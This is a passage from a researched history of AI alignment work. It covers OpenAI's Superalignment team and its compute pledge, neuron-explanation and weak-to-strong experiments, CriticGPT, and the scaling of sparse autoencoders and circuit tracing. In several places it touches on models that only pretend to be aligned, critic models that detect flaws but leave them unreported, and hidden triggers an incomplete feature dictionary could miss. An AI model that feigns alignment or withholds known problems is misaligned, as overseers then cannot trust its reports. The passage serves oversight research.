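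Leike doubted the team would exceed a hundred people before the deadline, because he wanted to scale up the work by "turning compute into alignment". Researchers could generate many critiques of the same answer and keep the best, or have a model explain every neuron in a network. Both rely far more on computing power than on staff time. OpenAI therefore promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. According to Leike, the secured compute included everything OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. He believed the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment so far and plausibly larger than all others combined.

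OpenAI gave no schedule for providing the computing power, so it could in principle deliver most of it in the fourth year. It also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not specifically to the new team. OpenAI called the team its chief basic research bet on this problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

### Why Leike wanted both lines

Leike divided alignment methods into *training* methods, which shape the model, and *validation* methods, which check the result without feeding back into training. Like Anthropic, he wanted a separate check because a well-behaved model might only be pretending to be aligned. He considered scalable oversight mainly a training method and interpretability mainly a validation method, while generalisation could be either.

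He suggested using them to check each other by training one model with scalable oversight and another by generalisation from easy tasks, then comparing their answers and examining both models with interpretability tools. If the models disagreed about whether a program contained a hidden flaw, researchers would at least know where to look.

He was cautious about interpretability, calling it "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment from behaviour alone, and he could not explain how a complete understanding of a network would by itself align a superintelligence. Still, he thought it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can record every neuron in a neural network exactly and change any of them at will, which neuroscientists would love to do with a brain. He did not think that interpretability had yet added much insight into language models. He would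 be impressed by a discovery about a reward model the size of GPT-4, for example that it rewarded some unwanted behaviour nobody had noticed. Such a finding could improve RLHF straight away.

He worried most about a company that doesn't know how aligned its model is. He imagined a system that is probably safe and could earn a billion dollars a week. A few experts still have doubts, so the company waits a week, then another, while their tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release the system grows. Better measurements would help the company decide even if they didn't improve the model, which is a reason to invest in interpretability without expecting it to solve alignment.

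Researchers also needed a way to measure how well scalable oversight worked. Filan worried that people and their AI assistants might gradually come to favour criticism that only sounds good. Leike proposed a test that did not require expert answers. Researchers make a copy of a response, add a subtle flaw to the copy, and randomly show people one of the two versions. They then compare how often people notice the flaw with and without an assistant.

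The same pairs can be used to test whether the assistant leaves out problems it can detect. Researchers train one version of the model to tell the good response from the flawed one, which measures how well it can detect the flaw. They have another version write a critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. Leike called the difference between the two results the *discriminator-critique gap*. A large gap means that the model can recognise problems it does not report. The discriminator serves much the same purpose as a probe, but it can draw on the whole network rather than on one set of activations.

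People also need to know enough to use the assistance. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, non-programmers who tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help did not know what to ask it. By mid-2024 OpenAI had published a substantial experiment on each of the three methods, beginning with interpretability.

### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. The project began with Nick Cammarata's idea of asking GPT-4 what a neuron responds to. He and his coauthor Gabriel Goh had previously worked on *Zoom In*, which covered part of one image model by hand. The new method covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

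*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of lecture notes for a university class, describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and picked the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. They gave GPT-4 these texts, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the explanation and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so an explanation that predicted them perfectly would score 1 and a useless one around 0.

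Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test. They replaced the real activations of a neuron $n$ with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how much its output changed:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the formula averages it over the tokens. The score is 1 if substituting the simulated activations leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0 if the explanation does no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation,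 which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The vast majority of neurons scored poorly. OpenAI's own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 of over 300,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and describes most of those neurons as not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even when the test included the texts on which the neurons were most active. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, which is discouraging for a method meant to scale. Scores rose slowly as the explaining model became more capable, but people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

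Polysemantic neurons were one likely reason, since no short description fits them. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for directions in the activations that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted it to fit the explanation better, and repeated this. In layer 10 the average score rose to 0.718. But this procedure looks for directions that GPT-4 can describe, so it may miss others that are important to the model's computation.

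Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), most of them at Stanford and none at OpenAI, checked the results in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each, they collected sentences containing words that the explanation covered and sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the covered words, and the explanations accounted for only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

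Within this high-scoring group, OpenAI's score did not predict which explanations were more accurate. Huang and colleagues traced this to the ten texts used for scoring, five on which the neuron was highly active and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the scoring reveals the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, makes a similar criticism using the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". This kind of scoring barely penalises an explanation that just names the word "stop", even though that explanation is too broad.

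Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons causally affected how the model used the concepts in their explanations. For a neuron said to represent years, they would give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its activation from a sentence containing another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role that their explanations implied.

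The method was therefore far from ready as a validation tool, and OpenAI itself wrote that it had a long way to go before it could detect behaviour such as dishonesty. But the division of labour in *Language models can explain neurons* lasted. The paper had shown that one model can write explanations and another can score them, at a scale people could never match, and researchers could apply the same method to better units than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Anthropic used a similar approach to explain features it had found in Claude with a sparse autoencoder. By then, some of OpenAI's neuron researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to GPT-4.

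### A weak model supervises a strong one

The generalisation team, led by Collin Burns, published its main result in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than it. No superintelligence existed to experiment on, so the team substituted a small model for the people and a large model for the superintelligence.

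They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, with its usual mistakes, and the large model learned from those labels. If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would end up no better. But it might already know from pretraining how to do the task and need the labels only to recognise what people wanted. To measure this, the researchers also trained the large model directly on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

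$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered $(75 - 60)/(90 - 60) = 0.5$, or half of the gap. A value of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

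On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded it for giving its own confident answers even when they contradicted the labels. This brought its performance close to that of GPT-3.5, a far more capable model than its supervisor.

The method did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, where large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. In chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors did almost no better than those supervisors. Remedies that helped on one kind of task did not consistently help on the others. Of these weaknesses, the poor result on preferences matters most for the Superalignment plan, because reward models predict preferences in RLHF and Leike had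 hoped to use generalisation to train better ones.

Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their experiment may have been too easy. A superhuman model could be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so more likely to learn them than GPT-4 was to learn a small model's mistakes. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks, so GPT-4 may have learned them indirectly from human work, but no such examples would exist for abilities that people don't have. The experiments measured only accuracy, and the large model had no goals that conflicted with its supervisor's, although press accounts sometimes described the result as a weaker model controlling a stronger one.

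### A critic trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT, which flagged the flawed directory check in the earlier example, was the scalable oversight group's attempt to train an assistant for evaluating code. McAleese and colleagues needed training programs with known flaws, so they asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just found it in a review. This resembles the paired test Leike had described a year before, with people planting the flaws.

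CriticGPT was itself trained with a form of RLHF. Contractors compared several critiques of the same program and, in rating them, considered whether each one found the planted bug, invented problems, or complained about trivial ones.

A critic that reports more problems tends to find more real bugs but also to raise more false alarms. The researchers adjusted this balance after training. They had the model write many critiques of each program, quoting different passages, and chose between them by adding a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score. Raising the bonus favoured thoroughness over accuracy. The method also let them use more computing power to improve oversight, as Leike had wanted.

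The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made. This was an important addition to the tests with planted bugs, since bugs that people invent may differ from those a model produces. The preference is still a human judgement, and the project exists because such judgements can be wrong. Most of the programs were also short, and the bugs were often in one place, as in the directory check, where the flaw is in a single comparison. The results provide little evidence about problems spread over several files of a large project.

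The experiment also did not settle Filan's worry about criticism that merely sounds good. Researchers knew what the critic should find when bugs had been planted, but not when errors had occurred naturally. An overseer of a more capable model would depend on the critic to catch those natural errors.

### May 2024: the end of the team

Superalignment no longer existed when the CriticGPT paper came out in June 2024. Sutskever had been absent from work since November 2023, when he and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff protested, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever officially left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

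Leike explained his departure on X, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. At least six other safety researchers from various OpenAI teams had left in the preceding months.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the pledged 20%. OpenAI assigned computing power in a quarterly budget, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. The sources said that management routinely refused these requests, although the team's total use was far below the promised share. One said that the shortage had prevented some of the team's more ambitious research. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

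Five sources said the trouble became worse after the November dispute, when the team lost Sutskever's influence with management, but another said it had been there from the start. One source also said OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, or whether it would provide that share in equal yearly parts.

All of these people spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed on the central point, which fits what Leike wrote under his own name, so the team probably received much less than it had reason to expect. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the exact terms of its pledge, because the four years had barely begun and other teams' work might have counted too. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this. Kahn's sources do not appear to have said whether oversight or interpretability suffered more.

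Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. In the parts of their reply that Kahn reports, they did not address the missing computing power. They described a future shift in emphasis from theoretical work on how to make later, more powerful models safe toward more testing of the models OpenAI was developing.

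## 2023 to early 2025: what scaling interpretability to large models took

OpenAI's attempt to have GPT-4 describe single neurons mostly failed, probably in part because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind turned to sparse autoencoders, which are used to find units in a model's activations that are easier to interpret. In October 2023 Anthropic published results for a one-layer model. By June 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had applied the method to commercial models, which took far more engineering than Anthropic's early interpretability papers had.

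### Why single neurons mix meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea from *Zoom In* that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

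As with the cars and dogs in InceptionV1, this works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is active on a small share of inputs. If many were active together, their overlaps would add up. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study, points out that this interference would cancel what the network gained by packing in extra features.

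Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition by letting only a few neurons be active at a time. Even when only one neuron could be active, neurons still mixed unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy model. Training a language model minimises its loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the correct token in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training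 therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the toy model has no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully readable neurons in language models. They turned to the other solution named in *Zoom In*, separating the features of a model after it has been trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the list of numbers the model computes at one point for one token, and converts it into activations for $F$ features. $F$ is usually much larger than the length of the list. The decoder then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the few features that are active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

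$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training chooses the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

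$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right]$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty on feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Multiplying by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ prevents training from reducing the penalty simply by making activations tiny and directions very long.

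A made-up example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers but represents three concepts, with these directions:

- Arabic script: $(1, 0)$
- DNA sequences: $(-0.6, 0.8)$
- legal text: $(-0.6, -0.8)$

A DNA sequence of strength 5 produces the activation $(-3, 4)$. Legal text of the same strength produces $(-3, -4)$, so the first number alone can't distinguish the two. If the encoder weights equal the directions and all offsets are zero, the encoder computes $-3$ for Arabic, $5$ for DNA and $-1.4$ for legal text. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving $0$, $5$ and $0$. The decoder then multiplies the DNA direction by 5 and recovers $(-3, 4)$ exactly.

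Feature activations of 6, 10 and 5 would also rebuild $(-3, 4)$ perfectly, but they would suggest that the text was all three things at once. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 21 for these activations and 5 for the correct ones, so minimizing the loss selects the correct ones.

The penalty also distorts the result. Lowering the DNA activation from 5 to 4.5 adds an error of 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so training produces a value that is too low. Researchers call this *shrinkage*. The method is also less accurate when concepts overlap. If Arabic script and DNA both have strength 5, the layer produces $(2, 4)$, and the encoder detects both features but gives each a strength of only 2.

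In a real dictionary, training finds the directions, and researchers then look at the texts that activate each one to work out what it represents.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They collected the neurons' activations at 8 billion points in text and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them, concentrating on one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The single neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a study of neurons would have missed the feature. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The dictionary was trained without any information about the model's predictions,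 so this was independent evidence that the model used the feature.

A one-layer model is convenient because it probably has few features and because each feature affects its output almost directly. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, and Templeton and colleagues write that finding out was a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team over the following eight months. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and studied its *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They took activations only from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features.

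On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

One feature responded to errors in code. It activated on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to calls with invalid inputs. When the researchers forced the feature to three times its maximum value on a correct program, Claude produced an error message for a nonexistent error. When they forced it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have had without the fault.

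A reviewer checking the file-access function with the flawed directory check would want a feature of this kind. But the errors in these tests were blatant, so the tests don't show that the feature would respond to a plausible check that fails on one unusual path. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that responded both to insecure code and to discussions of security vulnerabilities, and others related to deception and power-seeking. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

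OpenAI published its study in June 2024, just after disbanding the Superalignment team, whose interpretability group had done the work. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise reconstruction error, which removes the cause of shrinkage, and researchers can directly choose how many features may be active by setting $k$.

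Both labs had trouble with *dead features*, which stop activating during training and waste the computing power spent on them. They counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens.

| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| | | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
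| | | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had half as many features as Anthropic's largest, but a greater number were still in use. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They prevented most of this by initializing each feature's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights, and by adding a small extra loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

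Google DeepMind's main contribution was Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, which it published in 2024 so that researchers elsewhere could study features without training their own autoencoders. Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that the method could be used on commercial models, but outsiders could not repeat their experiments because they had no access to those models' activations.

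### Access, storage and computing power

Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders can't calculate what the study cost. Activations are easier to obtain from models whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later modified software for running language models so that it also saved their activations. The company collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

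By the time Anthropic's team was working on the one-layer model, it had 100 billion activation data points of 1 kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes in total, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). A layer of 512 neurons produces about a kilobyte per token if each number takes two bytes. The published paper gives only 8 billion training points, which would take about 8 terabytes, and the post does not explain the difference.

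Larger models produce longer activation vectors. Take a hypothetical model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes. One token needs

$$8{,}192 \times 2 = 16{,}384 \text{ bytes}$$

per layer. Over 40 billion tokens, as many as Gao and colleagues used, that comes to about 655 terabytes for one layer. If the model had 80 layers, saving all of them would take more than 50,000 terabytes.

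The team also had to shuffle this data, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and an autoencoder can learn false patterns from their order. At first the data fitted on one graphics processor (GPU). Later Anthropic divided the shuffling between many jobs, but every job had to read the entire dataset to find its share, which took hours and eventually days.

The team solved this by shuffling the data in several passes. Each job shuffles a different part of the data and splits it into 100 smaller files. Combining the matching files from all jobs gives 100 sets, which a later pass can shuffle independently. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for 1,000. The technique wasn't new, but the team had to build a working version before it could run larger experiments. In June 2024 the team had 18 members and wanted to hire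 at least five senior engineers, because it expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability research.

The autoencoder itself can be larger than many language models. With 16 million features and the hypothetical activation size of 8,192, its encoder and decoder would contain

$$2 \times 16{,}000{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \approx 262 \text{ billion}$$

weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Gao and colleagues split their largest autoencoder into 512 parts to train it. They also wrote code that skipped most of the multiplications involving inactive features, which in theory saves up to five-sixths of the computation. A naive implementation could be ten times slower. Even so, they lacked the computing power to train the 16-million-feature dictionary until it stopped improving.

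### Choosing the size of a dictionary

Training autoencoders of many sizes at full scale would have taken too much compute, so labs trained small ones first and looked for *scaling laws*, regular relationships between size, data and error that they could extend to larger runs.

The computing power needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both and found that the lowest achievable loss fell steadily as they used more computing power. The best number of features and the best number of steps both increased with computing power, with features growing somewhat faster. They used this result to decide how long to train the 34-million-feature dictionary and extended a similar trend to set its learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights.

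For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary fully grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. A dictionary ten times larger would need about 4.5 times as much data and about 45 times as much computing power, since each token also takes more computation to process. They expected this favourable relationship to break down eventually, because the amount of relevant text per feature would shrink as dictionaries grew. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

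Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error left when $n$ features are available and $k$ may be active on any token:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The Greek letters are constants Gao and colleagues estimated from smaller GPT-4 autoencoders. An error of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average activation. With their constants and $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. The last term does not depend on $n$ and stays at about 0.20, so if the fit holds, adding features cannot bring the error below that. They suggest that some of the activations may be noise or have a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

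A scaling law also predicts only the quantity researchers chose to measure. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, but they had little confidence that this loss was the best guide. With enough features, an autoencoder could store a separate direction for nearly every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly from a single feature, without explaining any of them.

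### Naming millions of features and checking the names

When training ends, a feature is only a direction with a number attached. To interpret it, researchers look at texts on which it is active, and they need to do this for millions of features at once. Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for the strongest examples of each feature and also saved a larger random sample of weaker ones. It then had to find out how each feature responded to the words around its examples. Because the examples were scattered across the dataset, it first regrouped the saved activations by feature so that no job had to read them all.

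Language models did much of the labelling, using a procedure based on OpenAI's work on neurons. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Sonnet, then use them to predict activity on new text. On average, the explanations of features predicted activity better. In a random sample of features, 82% had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, so the dictionary did not simply duplicate the neurons.

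Using one Claude model to write and test explanations of another is partly circular, because both may find the same wrong description plausible. The choice of examples is another problem. Templeton and colleagues had Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four chosen features, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for a clear match. Strong activations matched the labels well, but weaker ones matched less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique, estimated by eye from the published graph that the best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the bridge in under 10% of the cases in which it was active at all.

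Templeton and colleagues care less about weak activations because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable for understanding a particular answer, but less reassuring for monitoring, where a system that responded to any activation, however weak, would mostly raise false alarms. They also found it hard to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present, since this requires a representative sample of texts about the concept.

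Changing a feature's activation gives evidence about its label that does not rely on anyone's reading of the examples. The researchers had labeled the bridge feature from texts in which it was active, then tested the label in conversations where the feature was otherwise inactive. When they set it to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Gao and colleagues instead measured a whole dictionary. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. Researchers usually compare this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, and on that scale the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance. But zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to ask how much computing power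 it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the altered GPT-4. It would take 10% of what GPT-4's pretraining had used, which shows a much larger loss of ability than the 98.2% figure suggests.

They also collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and checked whether any single feature could do each one. The correct answers came from existing datasets, not from a model's description of the feature, though someone still had to decide which concepts a good dictionary should contain. In another test, they removed features from GPT-2 one at a time. On their measure, each removal affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next-token predictions, compared with about 60% for removing one of the raw numbers in the residual stream. This suggests that features separate the model's computation more cleanly than the raw numbers do.

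Larger dictionaries did better on most of these measures. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random examples that activated GPT-4 features, instead of the strongest ones, they found that many features still responded to mixtures of things. These results did not show that features were more useful than simpler tools for a practical task. Researchers tested that more carefully in 2025.

### Circuit tracing

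A dictionary lists the concepts active at one point in a model. To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how those concepts lead to one another and to the output.

Templeton and colleagues began with a sentence that Sonnet had to complete: "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". They looked for features that made the model prefer "sad" to "happy". They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its activation by how strongly a small change in its direction would shift the output, then checked the estimates by turning features off one at a time. Of the two most important features, one responded to a wish to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responded to sadness and was active at "John feels", so the model had apparently already inferred something about John's mood. But with features from only one layer, the researchers couldn't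 see how it had made that inference.

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following such steps through the whole model. It uses a variation on the sparse autoencoder called a *transcoder*. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place, performing roughly the same step with a few active features instead of thousands of mixed neurons.

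Anthropic used *cross-layer* transcoders. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes them, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $z_\ell^j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at layer $\ell$, the rebuilt MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} \sum_j z_\ell^j\, \mathbf{W}_{\text{out},j}^{\ell \to \ell'}$$

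where $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out},j}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ is the direction that the feature writes to that layer. This responds to a problem that Templeton and colleagues had called fundamental. A network may spread one feature over several layers, and a dictionary for a single layer will then capture only part of it. A cross-layer feature can represent the whole thing once, which also makes the resulting diagram shorter.

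Replacing every MLP with transcoder features produces a *replacement model*. To study a particular prompt, researchers make three adjustments:

1. They run the original model and record where its attention heads look and how it rescales its activations.
2. They hold these values fixed in the replacement model.
3. They add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the rebuilt one.

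The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds for no other input, because the error terms belong to this one. With everything else fixed, the effects of features on each other simply add up. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

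where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. For example, a feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. If another contributes $-0.6$, the two together contribute 1.4. Drawing the features as points and these effects as arrows gives an *attribution graph*, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

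In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that understanding one graph took a few hours of human work even when the prompt had only tens of words. An overseer who wants to know why a model wrote several thousand lines of code would need a much faster method.

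The graphs are large because thousands of features can affect one answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calculates incoming effects for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory, and then removes weak connections. People still have to decide which of the remaining features belong together and what each group means. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate part of this work. People outside Anthropic can use the method through open-source software, including circuit-tracer and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

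The exact match with the original model can make the explanation look more complete than it is. The error terms make up for whatever the features fail to explain, so the match would be just as exact with a poor transcoder. If much of an answer depends on these terms, the graph can show that something is missing but not what it represents. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information a head passed on but not why the head attended to one word rather than another, which may be the decisive step in some answers.

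### What larger dictionaries did not solve

Templeton and colleagues estimated that even their largest dictionary was probably missing most of Sonnet's features, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion features in use, about 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

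An incomplete feature dictionary limits what an audit can conclude. A model might represent a rare and dangerous behaviour, such as a response to one particular trigger, without the dictionary having a feature for it. The rebuilt activations may still contain the information as a combination of broader features, but an auditor who searches the labels would not find it. Templeton and colleagues thought that using their methods to collect all the features from every layer would take much more computing power than training the model. They called this untenable and asked for more efficient algorithms.

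The list of features also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. The Sonnet dictionary with 1 million features had one for San Francisco. In its place, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two narrower features, and the 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven. None of these is obviously the correct way to divide the concept, and an experiment on "the San Francisco feature" could have different results depending on the dictionary used.

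Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They took no firm position but had some evidence that models are made of features. When they trained a second one-layer model from different random starting values, its dictionary also contained an Arabic feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original. In 2025, however, researchers at EleutherAI trained large autoencoders on the same activations from an open Llama model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Finding a feature in several dictionaries is therefore better evidence that it is real than finding it in one, but each additional dictionary requires another full training run.

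## Mid-2024 to 2025: how three labs divided the work between teams

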